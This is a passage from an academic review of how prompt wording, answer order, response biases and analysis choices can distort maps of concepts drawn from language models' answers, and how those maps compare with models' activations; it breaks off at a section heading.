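Researchers can test the artefact view separately at each step of the procedure, from writing the questions to fitting the dimensions. They have measured several sources of artefact in language models and know how to control for most of them.

### The choice of questions

Suppose a researcher adds one question to the table of tools and animals, "does the name begin with s?"

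| | alive? | metal? | cuts? | begins with s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hammer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| saw | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| snake | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| lizard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row for saw now has length √3, and the row for snake has length √2. The cosine falls from 0.71 to 0.58 for hammer and saw, falls from 1 to 0.71 for snake and lizard, and rises from 0 to 0.41 for saw and snake. Adding two more questions with the same pattern of answers ("does the name contain an s?" and "does it come after 'rabbit' in a dictionary?") raises the cosine between saw and snake to 0.67, and snake replaces hammer as saw's nearest neighbour.

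Every answer in this table is correct, and a model may well represent spelling internally. The artefact is in how much each property counts. The cosine weights every column equally, so a property's influence depends on how many questions involve it, which need not match the property's weight among the model's activations. An RSA doesn't always reveal this problem. With one spelling question added, the correlation with the invented activations in the earlier example is still 0.92, because those values happened to place saw and snake slightly closer than the other tool-animal pairs.

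Suresh and colleagues had GPT-3 choose the properties by listing them. The columns therefore depend on what the model mentions, and it may omit a property that sharply separates two concepts. A more general control is to collect a large pool of questions, split it at random, build a map from each half and correlate the distances in the two maps. High agreement means the map doesn't depend on which questions from the pool the researcher used. It can't show that the pool was balanced, since two halves of a pool full of spelling questions would also agree very well.

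### Wording and template

Small changes to a prompt can change the answer. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, describe an example from BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Given a person's name followed by "has the position of" and a blank, BERT predicted "bishop" 9.5% of the time. Adding "a" before the blank raised this to 50.9%. "Bishop" was the correct answer 27.3% of the time.

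Wording can also change where a model falls on a map of cultural values. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions from an international values survey and placed the answers on a two-dimensional map calculated from the answers of 88 countries. They varied the instruction before each question, using three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) and ten descriptions of the respondent, such as a typical person or a world citizen. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units, a distance comparable to those between countries. Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11.

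For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers when the same prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is their standard deviation over the 30 instructions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs.

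This is a strict test because Nguyen and Ahmad added the two standard deviations to get an upper bound on the noise, and because the ratio describes a single answer to a single prompt. If the effects of the 30 instructions were independent, averaging over them would reduce the noise from wording to less than a fifth. They weren't fully independent, though, since the friendly and combative tones both moved the models, on average, towards the same quarter of the map. The signal in the ratio is also the difference between models, whereas a map of concepts depends on differences between items within one model, and the difference between a hammer and a snake may be much larger than the noise.

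Wording can matter very little when questions have a definite answer. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested four wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. Questions such as "are snakes alive?" are probably more like this test than like a survey of values. But Messing kept the answer format the same in all four wordings, so the 2.7% doesn't include any effect of changing the format.

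### Option order and labels

A preference for an answer's position can produce a map that looks meaningful. Suppose a researcher runs the odd-one-out task on hammer, lizard, saw and snake, always listing the words in alphabetical order, and a model always rejects the first word. From hammer, lizard and saw, it rejects hammer, so lizard and saw count as the similar pair. Across the four possible triplets, it pairs saw with snake both times they appear together and never pairs hammer with anything.

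If a model always rejects the first word and every triplet lists its words in the same order, a single dimension can predict the model's choices. For hammer, lizard, saw and snake, listed in that order, the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the model's choice in all four triplets under the SPoSE formula. The same dimension, extended to more words, would also predict triplets left out of the fitting, although the model never compared any meanings. Predicting new choices is therefore evidence of stable similarities only if the researcher shuffles the words in every triplet. A model that always rejects the first word then makes contradictory choices, which no embedding can predict.

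Actual biases are usually weaker than this. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model chose between two statements, with each pair shown in both orders. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Repeating 493 identical requests changed the winner in only 1.4% of cases, so most of the reversals came from order rather than chance. Even so, the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982.

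An average can hide such changes. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examined how often a model chose "unknown" instead of a substantive answer. Using one fixed order misstated the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the items switched between an answer and "unknown" when the options were rotated. The second number is the relevant one because a feature space consists of individual items. In the original table of twelve answers, one wrong cell is 8% of the table. If that cell marks the snake as something that cuts, the cosine between saw and snake rises from 0 to 0.5. In a table with hundreds of questions, though, unsystematic errors mostly cancel.

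The direction of the bias varies too much to correct with a fixed number. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in recent models, but GPT-5-mini shifted by 23.3 points towards the last option in a yes/no format and by 15.8 points towards the first when it restated its answer freely. *SCOPE* (2025) found that some models favoured the first of four options and others the last. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale moved the average answer of a 3.5-billion-parameter model by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale. To correct for this, the study reversed the scale for half of the samples so that the two shifts offset each other.

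*GYROval* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models preferred particular labels, such as "A" or "B", more strongly than particular positions. It concludes that telling a model the options are in random order doesn't remove the bias, and that changing the order is the only workable remedy for models that researchers can reach only through a commercial interface. The number of options matters too. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two-point scales matched human opinions considerably worse than scales with four or more points, which is a reason for caution with yes/no tables.

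### A tendency to agree

People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. The same habit in a model makes the items in a table of answers look more similar. If a model answers "yes" to two further questions about all four items in the original table, the cosine between hammer and lizard rises from 0 to 0.67. A researcher can remove this effect by subtracting each column's average, which turns a column of identical answers into zeros. The correction fails when the habit is stronger for some items than for others.

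In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, replacing the neutral question with the plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

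Braun's counts can also be read as showing that most of the models lean towards "yes". A model that judged only the clause would answer "yes" to exactly one of the "agree" and "disagree" versions, so half of its answers to the two versions together would be "yes". In the English counts, the share is between 60% and 65% for four of the models and 49% for GPT-4o. Braun reaches a different conclusion because he compares the number of "no" answers with the neutral count for the second option, even in the "disagree" version, where "no" stands for the first. Some models may also have overlooked the negation, which would have a similar effect.

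### A factor without content

A response habit can also create what looks like a psychological dimension. Suppose a large group of people answers ten questions on unrelated topics. If half the variance in each answer comes from the respondent's tendency to agree and the other half from independent noise, answers to any two questions will correlate at 0.5.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the weighted sum of the answers that varies most between respondents. With ten standardised answers the total variance is 10, and the first component has a variance of

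1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5

or 55% of the total. Each of the other nine components holds 5%. If all ten questions happened to be about worrying, a researcher would probably call the first component "anxiety". Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of whether the questions in a test belong together, would support the label. With k questions and an average correlation of r̄ it is

α = k·r̄ / [1 + (k − 1)·r̄]

which gives 5/5.5, or 0.91, a very good value for a personality test.

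A researcher can detect the habit of agreeing by including reverse-worded questions. If five questions are like "I worry about things" and five are like "I keep my cool", the researcher reverses the scores of the second five so that a high score always means more anxiety. Respondents who simply tend to agree will agree with both kinds, so the two kinds correlate at −0.5 after the reversal. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is then −0.06, and alpha falls to −1.1. If anxiety had produced the answers, every correlation would be 0.5 after the reversal, and alpha would still be 0.91. The first component accounts for 55% of the variance in both cases, so its size can't show whether agreement or anxiety produced the answers.

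Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this logic to 56 instruction-tuned models. They describe each answer as the sum of a trait θ, a response bias b and noise. On a scale with midpoint m, the expected averages are

forward-worded questions: θ + b

reverse-worded questions: 2m − θ + b

The trait estimate is m plus half the difference between the two averages, and the bias estimate is half their sum minus m. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4 on both kinds gets a neutral trait estimate of 3 and a bias estimate of 1.

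The two averages correlate negatively across respondents if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. If the correlation is ρ, the share of the variance due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism in a 300-item personality test, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variance in people and 84% in models. Across all five traits in the test, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five of the models gave the same number to every question, but leaving them out didn't change the sign of any correlation.

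Meyer and colleagues then compared 29 personality and risk instruments with different proportions of reverse-worded items. Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 when all or nearly all of the items ran in one direction, and it fell to around zero or below when the two directions were balanced. The correlation between an instrument's proportion of reversed items and its apparent consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. The pattern held when they read logits instead of generated answers and when they flipped the order of the options. The bias was weaker in the proprietary models but still present.

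This is strong evidence against many published personality profiles of language models, but it is less damaging to maps of concepts, for two reasons. First, the 81–90% figure describes differences between models, while a map of tools and animals describes differences between items in one model, and a bias that shifts every item equally drops out when the researcher subtracts the averages. Second, many of the test items presuppose a body or a will ("I like to go to parties"), so a model may have learned nothing relevant to them and its answers may reflect a response bias instead, whereas it could have learned the answer to a question like "Are snakes alive?"

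### Dimensions from any table

If a researcher fills a table for 50 models and 45 questionnaires with independent random numbers and runs a PCA on it, the first component holds about 8% of the variance, well above the 2.2% it would hold if all 45 components had equal shares. This happens because PCA picks the direction of greatest variance, and in a small table some direction always stands out by chance.

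Parallel analysis controls for this. The researcher generates many random tables of the same size, runs the same PCA on each, and keeps only the components of the real table that are larger than the corresponding random ones. But parallel analysis removes only dimensions that come from noise. In the example of the ten unrelated questions, random answers from 50 respondents would give a first component that explains about 20% of the variance, so parallel analysis would keep the agreement factor, which explains 55%.

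Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues analysed a real table of this size in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026). They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy to values and computed one score per questionnaire for each model. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, far more than chance would produce. This suggests that the models differ along a few broad dimensions rather than on 45 separate traits.

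To help identify the component, three raters judged 289 of the items without seeing the models' answers. Items about inner experience correlated positively with the component, and socially desirable items correlated negatively. Together, six rated properties explained 22.1% of the variation in these correlations, so much of the component remains unexplained. The component seems to partly reflect how readily a model attributes experiences to itself and how readily it gives socially desirable answers.

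Balancing a questionnaire with reverse-worded questions controls for answers that ignore the content, but it wouldn't detect a tendency to give socially approved answers. A model that chooses the approved answer will reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool", exactly as a calm respondent would. Meyer and colleagues point out that in their analysis social desirability would count as part of the trait.

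### Prompts that carry the answers

The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes fixed prompts from optimised ones, which an algorithm adjusts until the model gives more correct answers on a set of training facts. Optimised prompts had seemed to show that models store more facts than fixed prompts had revealed. Zhong and colleagues asked whether the extra facts came from the model or from the training facts used to optimise the prompts.

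Zhong and colleagues used LAMA, a collection of facts such as "Dante was born in Florence", divided into 41 relations such as place of birth. With hand-written prompts, BERT gave the right answer for 31.1% of the facts. AutoPrompt, which searches for a sequence of words to use as the prompt, raised this to 42.2%. Their own method, OptiPrompt, raised it to 48.6% by adjusting the prompt's input vectors directly, without requiring them to correspond to real words. The optimisation used 1,000 training facts for each relation, none of which were in the test.

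Some test facts can be guessed from the training facts without a language model, even though knowing where Dante was born shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born. Always guessing the most common answer in the training facts was right for 17.3% of the test facts. A simple statistical classifier that also used the words in the subject's name reached 24.6%. It learned, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

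To see whether prompts could exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues ran the same optimisation on a BERT model with random weights. This model had learned nothing, so any fact it seemed to know had to come from the optimisation. On a slightly smaller set of test facts, the results were:

| Prompt | Pretrained BERT | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 50.8% | 19.9% |

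Most of OptiPrompt's successes with random weights came from prompts that made the model give the most common answer every time. For the relation "continent", 72% of the test facts have the answer "Antarctica", and OptiPrompt got 72% right.

BERT may have learned some of the easily guessed facts in pretraining, so the difference between 50.8% and 19.9% doesn't measure what it learned. Zhong and colleagues therefore removed every fact that a model fitted only to the training facts could predict. On the remaining 23,493 facts, hand-written prompts scored 24.3%, AutoPrompt 26.7% and OptiPrompt 33.0%. AutoPrompt's lead over the hand-written prompts shrank from 11.1 points to 2.4, and OptiPrompt's shrank from 17.5 to 8.7. This test suggests that some of the improvement was real.

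A high score on a model with random weights proves that the prompts contain information about the answers, but a score of zero doesn't rule this out. AutoPrompt scored zero with the random model because its search could exploit the pattern in the training answers only with a working model. With the pretrained model, its prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time.

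Questions that a researcher writes in advance carry no training facts in this way. But a researcher who tries twenty wordings and keeps the one whose map looks most human is doing a prompt search by hand, so the same precautions apply. The researcher can choose the wording on one set of items and test it on another, or repeat the whole selection with an untrained model. Comparing the logits for "Yes" and "No" gives a full table even from an untrained model, and any structure in that table comes from the prompts, the architecture or the analysis.

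A simpler check is to ask the question without an item. Youssef and colleagues describe correction methods that use neutral inputs to estimate a model's preference for certain answers, then adjust the probabilities. If the log-odds of "yes" are 1.5 for "Is a snake alive?" and 1.2 when a meaningless word replaces "snake", only 0.3 of the 1.5 is due to the word "snake".

### Crossing properties with methods

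A defender of the read-out view can accept all these effects and reply that psychologists know how to measure them. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which the researcher measures at least two properties, each with at least two methods, and compares the correlations. If the answers reflect the properties, measures of the same property should correlate even when the methods differ. Measures of different properties will correlate whenever they share a method if the answers reflect the method instead.

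For example, a researcher could ask a model about the danger and the size of a hundred animals, once with ratings from 1 to 7 and once with choices between pairs ("which is more dangerous?"). The four measures have six correlations across the animals. Here are two invented sets of results:

| Measures | Results that favour the properties | Results that favour the method |
|---|---|---|
| danger (rating) and danger (choice) | 0.75 | 0.20 |
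| size (rating) and size (choice) | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| danger (rating) and size (rating) | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| danger (choice) and size (choice) | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| danger (rating) and size (choice) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| size (rating) and danger (choice) | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In the first set, the two measures of danger correlate much more strongly with each other than either does with a measure of size. In the second, danger ratings correlate more strongly with size ratings than with danger measured by choices. A researcher who used only ratings would see the correlation of 0.70 and might report that the model treats large animals as dangerous. The same comparison works for whole maps, with RSA scores in place of correlations.

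Campbell and Fiske wanted the methods to be as independent as possible, but two prompts to the same model aren't very independent. For instance, ratings and choices could both be biased towards familiar animals, and the shared bias would look like agreement about danger. When methods give different maps, as Suresh and colleagues found for GPT-3, the formats may have distorted one stable space, or the prompts may have formed different spaces.

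### Splitting the variance

With more wordings and formats, a researcher can estimate how much each contributes. For one property, such as danger, each answer is a sum of parts:

answer = average + item + wording + format + item × wording + item × format + remainder

The wording term shifts the answers for all items equally. If hammer, saw and snake get 3, 5 and 8 under one wording and 4, 6 and 9 under another, the differences between them are unchanged, and so is the map. The item × wording interaction measures how much more a wording affects some items than others. If the second wording instead gives 5, 3 and 8, hammer and saw swap positions. Only the interactions and the remainder can rearrange a map, so a large effect of wording on the average answer is not by itself evidence against the structure.

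Separating these terms requires using every wording with every item. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats the changes to each question as specific to that question, so it measures the total effect of rewording but can't separate a general shift from an interaction.

The estimates also show how to improve the measurement. This approach, known as generalizability theory, is the basis of Messing's framework. With n_w wordings and n_f formats, the reliability of the differences between items is

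reliability = V_item / [V_item + V_iw/n_w + V_if/n_f + V_rest/(n_w·n_f)]

where V_iw and V_if are the variances of the two interactions. Suppose V_item is 5, each interaction is 2 and the remainder is 1. One wording in one format gives a reliability of 0.50. Twenty wordings in the same format give 0.70, while four wordings in each of four formats give 0.82 with fewer queries. Rewording a yes/no question can't average out an effect of the yes/no format.

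In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) applied this kind of analysis to words. Ten open models rated over 100,000 words on 14 scales, including concreteness, valence and how strongly people experience the thing named through smell or touch. Each model rated each word five times, giving 74.9 million ratings. On average, 32.1% of the variance in ratings came from differences between words on which the models agreed, and 16.9% came from how individual models treated particular words. The remaining 51% came from models' general leanings towards high or low ratings and from noise.

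The deviations that make up the 16.9% were partly systematic. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other scales than from those of other models, which supports the idea that each model has its own arrangement. But each scale had only one wording, and every prompt asked for a single number. If a model reacted to that format consistently, but differently for different words, the 16.9% would include that reaction.

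Differences between items can account for just as small a share of the variation when models score longer texts. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in such scores, averaged over the qualities scored. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of scoring model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the final estimate, and wording for less than 0.5%. Both results concern comparisons across models, so they don't limit how reliable a map from a single model can be.

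Reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity, as Nguyen and Ahmad and Messing both emphasise. Meyer and colleagues found that the response biases in their study were stable within each model, in direction and in size. The five models that gave the same number to every question were perfectly consistent. If a model rates familiar words as less dangerous under every wording and format, the analysis will include that bias in the item term, and averaging won't remove it. To detect it, a researcher needs a measurement that doesn't come from the answers, such as the words' frequency in ordinary text or the model's activations.

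## The view that the prompt forms the structure it reveals

Comparing a model's answers with its activations requires giving it some text, and the activations depend on that text. On the context-formed view, they depend on it so strongly that the model has no single arrangement of concepts to read out. Suresh and colleagues base this view on the transformer's architecture. They argue that because GPT-3 computes each word's vector as a weighted average of vectors from the surrounding text, it is unclear whether any word has a meaning independent of its context. They contrast this with theories of human memory in which a single conceptual core, largely unaffected by the current task, supports behaviour in many tasks.

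If this view is right, pretraining fixes the rule that turns a text into vectors, but hammer, saw and snake are arranged relative to one another only within a particular text. This arrangement is in the activations, so it isn't an artefact of the questions or the analysis. But it may disappear under another prompt, so it isn't the stable space assumed in the read-out view.

The architectural argument shows that context can change a word's vector, but not by how much. A word's vector starts out the same in every text, and the layers only add to it. A prompt that shifts every word's vector equally leaves the distances between them unchanged. Only experiments can show whether prompts change those distances.

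### Which vectors a question can affect

In GPT-3, attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the vectors for "alligators" in "Are alligators ectothermic?" contain no information from "ectothermic". They are identical in every question that begins "Are alligators". The property can affect only later vectors, including the one from which the model predicts "Yes" or "No". So these questions can't change the animal's vectors, although they may arrange the final vectors differently for each property.

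The other two prompts in the study by Suresh and colleagues differ on this point. The rating prompt explained a scale from 1 to 7 before naming the two concepts, so the concepts' vectors could depend on the scale. The triplet prompt named all three concepts before asking about similarity.

### Thirty concepts and three tasks

Suresh and colleagues estimated the structure of their 30 tools, reptiles and amphibians in three ways, first with people and then with models. The human feature lists came from Belgian data, in which 1,003 people had listed features in Dutch and four raters had judged which features applied to which concepts. For the triplets, 18 online workers in the United States made 3,600 choices about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. For the similarity ratings, ten online workers scored all 435 pairs.

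Procrustes analysis compares two maps by shifting, rotating and rescaling one until it fits the other as closely as possible. The squared correlation is then the share of variation in one map that the other accounts for. Among the human maps, this share was 0.96 between feature lists and triplets, 0.84 between feature lists and ratings, and 0.72 between triplets and ratings.

GPT-3's maps accounted for these shares of the variation in the human maps:

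| GPT-3's map | Human feature lists | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| verified feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's ratings also accounted for less than half the variation in its two other maps. Its verified feature lists did better, sharing 72% of their variation with its triplet map and 66% with a map from its hidden layer. Suresh and colleagues treat this as the one exception to a general lack of coherence. But the lowest agreement between human maps was also 72%, so much of the evidence against GPT-3 comes from the rating task alone.

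The rating task may have failed for ordinary reasons. GPT-3's map seems to be based on one rating per pair, while the human map averages ten people's ratings. GPT-3 may also have used the scale badly, an artefact of the answer format. Suresh and colleagues would have needed the activations under each task's prompt to tell a distorted answer from a newly formed space, but they compared the answers with only one set of internal vectors.

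The agreement between the other two maps also calls for caution. GPT-3's own lists contained 786 combinations of a concept and a property. When asked about all 17,400 combinations, it affirmed 7,845, or about 262 properties per concept, and some of these may reflect a bias toward answering "yes". As with RSA scores, the coarse division between tools and animals could account for much of the agreement, in people as well as in GPT-3.

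The triplet answers were at least consistent with each other. An embedding fitted to 90% of GPT-3's choices predicted 78% of the rest, compared with 75% for people. Suresh and colleagues also had some models reason step by step before answering. This brought the models' maps closer to the human ones, but only some of the models became more coherent across tasks, and none came close to human coherence.

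GPT-3 is several generations older than the models of 2025 and 2026, which probably handle rating scales much better. Only repeating all three tasks would show whether its results hold for them. More recent experiments test the architectural argument differently, by giving words new neighbours in the context and recording how their vectors move.

### Giving words new neighbours

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a sequence by repeatedly moving from one word to a random neighbour, then gave it to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, without mentioning the grid. They averaged the model's activations over each word's recent occurrences and plotted the averages on their first two principal components.

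With a long enough sequence, the plot for a late layer reproduced the grid. In another experiment, the words were arranged on a ring, with "apple" and "orange" far apart. The two words were still close together in layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26.

To measure the change, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours move closer together. It would also fall to zero if every word had the same vector, so they repeated the measurement with standardised vectors and got similar but noisier results. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions of the next word began to improve quickly.

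Rearranging words this way takes a lot of context. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) used a ring of 16 words and found only part of the ring after 200 tokens and a clear ring after 1,400. Park and colleagues found that the context needed before accuracy rose quickly grew with the size of the grid, following a power law. A yes/no question has perhaps ten or twenty tokens and seldom contradicts anything the model has learned. The experiments therefore show that context can rearrange words, but they don't show that a short question about hammers does so.

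Days of the week are a harder case, because the model already arranges them in a circle in calendar order. Park and colleagues gave them a new, shuffled order in the prompt. The first two principal components of the activations kept the calendar order, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. The learned arrangement therefore remained despite a prompt that contradicted it, as the read-out view predicts. But once the model had seen enough examples, its predictions followed the new order. A researcher with only those predictions would have recovered the new circle and missed the old one, which accounted for more of the variation in the activations.

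### Is the new arrangement used?

The words' vectors can form a grid even if the model hasn't inferred one. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) points out that every word in the walk follows one of its neighbours. Some attention heads, the parallel units of an attention component, copy information from the previous token into the current one, so a word's vector, averaged over many occurrences, becomes a mixture of its own vector and those of its neighbours.

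Six words on a ring are enough to show the effect. Suppose the words start with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each vector then has the average of its two neighbours added to it. The cosine similarity between vectors rises from 0 to 0.67 for neighbours and to 0.17 for words two steps apart, and stays at 0 for opposite words. This simple mixing has arranged the vectors in a ring. The same step applied to 16 random vectors recovered the four-by-four grid.

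On this account, the model predicts correctly by copying earlier pairs, so if "bird" followed "apple" earlier, it predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Disabling the 32 attention heads most involved in finding these earlier successors cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid intact. Disabling the 32 heads that most strongly copy from the previous token cut accuracy to about 0.30 and disrupted the grid. Disabling 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85.

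Even if the grid is a by-product, the prompt still formed it. Arditi's explanation mainly weakens the further claim that the model uses the grid to produce its answers. If the model answers by copying, a map computed from its answers could match the activations even though the model never used the activations' geometry.

Other experiments suggest that the geometry contributes to the model's predictions. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed three directions that held most of the grid, and the probability the model assigned to valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions had no noticeable effect. When the same words were arranged differently, the grid appeared in almost unrelated directions, so the model doesn't seem to keep a permanent plane for such maps.

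Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. They report that the activations held both arrangements at once, in perpendicular directions. Principal components are always perpendicular, so this is weaker evidence for two separate maps than it sounds. Their steering result is more informative. Adding a "grid minus ring" direction to the activations moved the predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. They conclude that copying and inferred structure work together.

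### Changing the task

If the model had built a general map of the words, it should be able to use the map for other tasks. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. The models reliably predicted valid neighbours when they continued a walk directly, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a reply, only a few formatting tokens later. The activations during the walk reflected the layout equally well in both cases.

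In a second task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as "go two steps down the grid", and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the models were right only about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word instead, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The words' vectors also reflected the grid less well in the examples than during the walk. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading reasoning models of 2025, had some success when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

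The arrangement faded when the words appeared in a different kind of text, as the context-formed view predicts. But the experimenters had invented the arrangement, and the models had seen it only once. What a model learns about hammers from an enormous amount of text may carry over between tasks much better.

### Prompts of ordinary length

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, put texts from eight datasets into 26 templates. Twenty templates added short instructions, five for each of four tasks (detecting toxic comments, judging sentiment, identifying the topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Five added random words, and one added nothing. They used BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 to turn each result into a vector, then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the correct label from the vectors. If prompts prepare the vectors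 for a task, a probe for sentiment should do best when the prompt asks about sentiment.

The prompts changed the probes' accuracy, but relevant prompts didn't consistently help more than irrelevant ones. On toxic comments and film reviews, BERT's vectors generally gave better results with any prompt, even random words, while GPT-2's gave worse ones. As a control, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy computed the vectors for the template and the text separately and averaged them, which shifts every text's vector by the same amount. The differences between prompts then almost disappeared, so the effect of a real prompt must come from its interaction with the text inside the model.

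These results don't settle how far prompts rearrange a space. A probe measures only whether a property can be read from the vectors. A prompt could therefore give every text new neighbours without changing the probe's score, as an invertible linear map can. The models were also small and old, and had no training in following instructions. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy warn that larger, instruction-tuned models may behave differently.

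### Projection or formation

A supporter of the read-out view can accept that different tasks give different maps and still believe in one stable space, because each task may use only some of its dimensions. Suppose a model permanently stores these values:

| | sharp | metal |
|---|---|---|
| hammer | 0 | 1 |
| saw | 1 | 1 |
| thorn | 1 | 0 |

A task about materials uses only the second column, which puts hammer and saw at the same point. A task about cutting uses only the first, which puts saw and thorn at the same point. The squared Procrustes correlation between the two maps is 0.25, although the stored values never changed. Tasks can therefore show low agreement even when the space is stable.

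In general, projection means that the vector z_t(i) behind the answers about item i in task t is

z_t(i) = W_t x(i) + c_t

where W_t and c_t depend on the task and x(i) doesn't. The condition that Marconato and colleagues state for a linearly represented question has the same form. Formation means that no such x exists, because the prompt creates distinctions that weren't there before. The shuffled weekdays are an example, since their new order had to form before any task could use it.

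Projection is a more natural explanation for the results from questions about materials and cutting, which name different properties, than for GPT-3's ratings and triplets, where both prompts asked about similarity in general. A defender of projection would have to explain why rating similarity from 1 to 7 makes the model use different dimensions than choosing between two words does, when people produce similar maps in both tasks.

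Finding a space that fits all the tasks afterwards proves nothing, because a researcher can always build one by joining the coordinates from every task into one long vector and letting each task's map W_t pick out its own part. High-dimensional activations cause the same problem. Llama-3.1-8B's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, so with 30 concepts in general position, a linear map plus an offset can reproduce any set of answers exactly, even random ones.

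To test this view, a researcher can check whether a single space predicts answers on a task that wasn't used to build it. For example, they could build a map of the 30 concepts from feature lists and triplets, then use the ratings among 20 of them to estimate how much weight each dimension should get. If the ratings reflect the same space, the map should predict the 45 ratings among the other ten concepts almost as well as a second round of ratings would. If the rating prompt forms a different arrangement, the predictions should be clearly worse, though they could still beat chance because any sensible arrangement separates tools from animals. If the researcher builds the map from activations instead, they would also have to vary the prompt used to record them, because the prompt may affect how well the activations agree with forced-choice answers.

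The closest positive evidence comes from *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), which used representations from language models, including LLaMA3-70B, to predict human behaviour. The representations predicted similarity judgments, odd-one-out choices, and ratings for 52 category-feature combinations, and they matched the structure of categories. One kind of representation can thus support several tasks, as projection requires. But the study predicted people's answers, so the model's own answers could still come from spaces that each prompt forms.

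## Do the answers match the model's own activations?

With an open model, researchers can map the same words twice, once from the model's answers and once from its activations, and compare the two maps. Suresh and colleagues did this for thirty concepts, using a hidden layer of GPT-3. Schiekiera and colleagues did it for 5,000 English nouns in eight models, and their study is the most direct test of whether a model's answers recover its internal arrangement of words.

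### Building both maps

The eight instruction-tuned models have 7 to 14 billion parameters and include versions of Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen. They completed 12.5 million forced-choice trials and 5 million free-association trials. The forced-choice prompt explained the task, gave one worked example (for "dog", the answer was "cat" and "leash"), and named the cue and its 16 candidates. About 85% of the first answers followed the rules. Repeating the request raised this to 96%, though Mistral-7B reached only 87%.

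The similarity between two cues comes from their whole rows of answers. "Hammer" and "saw" are similar if the model tends to pick the same words for both, such as "nail" and "wood", even if it never picks "saw" for "hammer".

For the activations, Schiekiera and colleagues placed each noun in four kinds of text:

- 50 sentences from the web that contain the noun, with the resulting vectors averaged
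- the question "What is the meaning of the word …?"
- the forced-choice prompt without its candidates
- the free-association prompt

Leaving out the candidates should not change the noun's vector, because they come after the noun. At every layer, Schiekiera and colleagues subtracted the average vector of all the nouns from each noun's vector and computed cosines between the results. They correlated these cosines, over 500,000 pairs of nouns, with the similarities from the answers.

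### How well the maps agree

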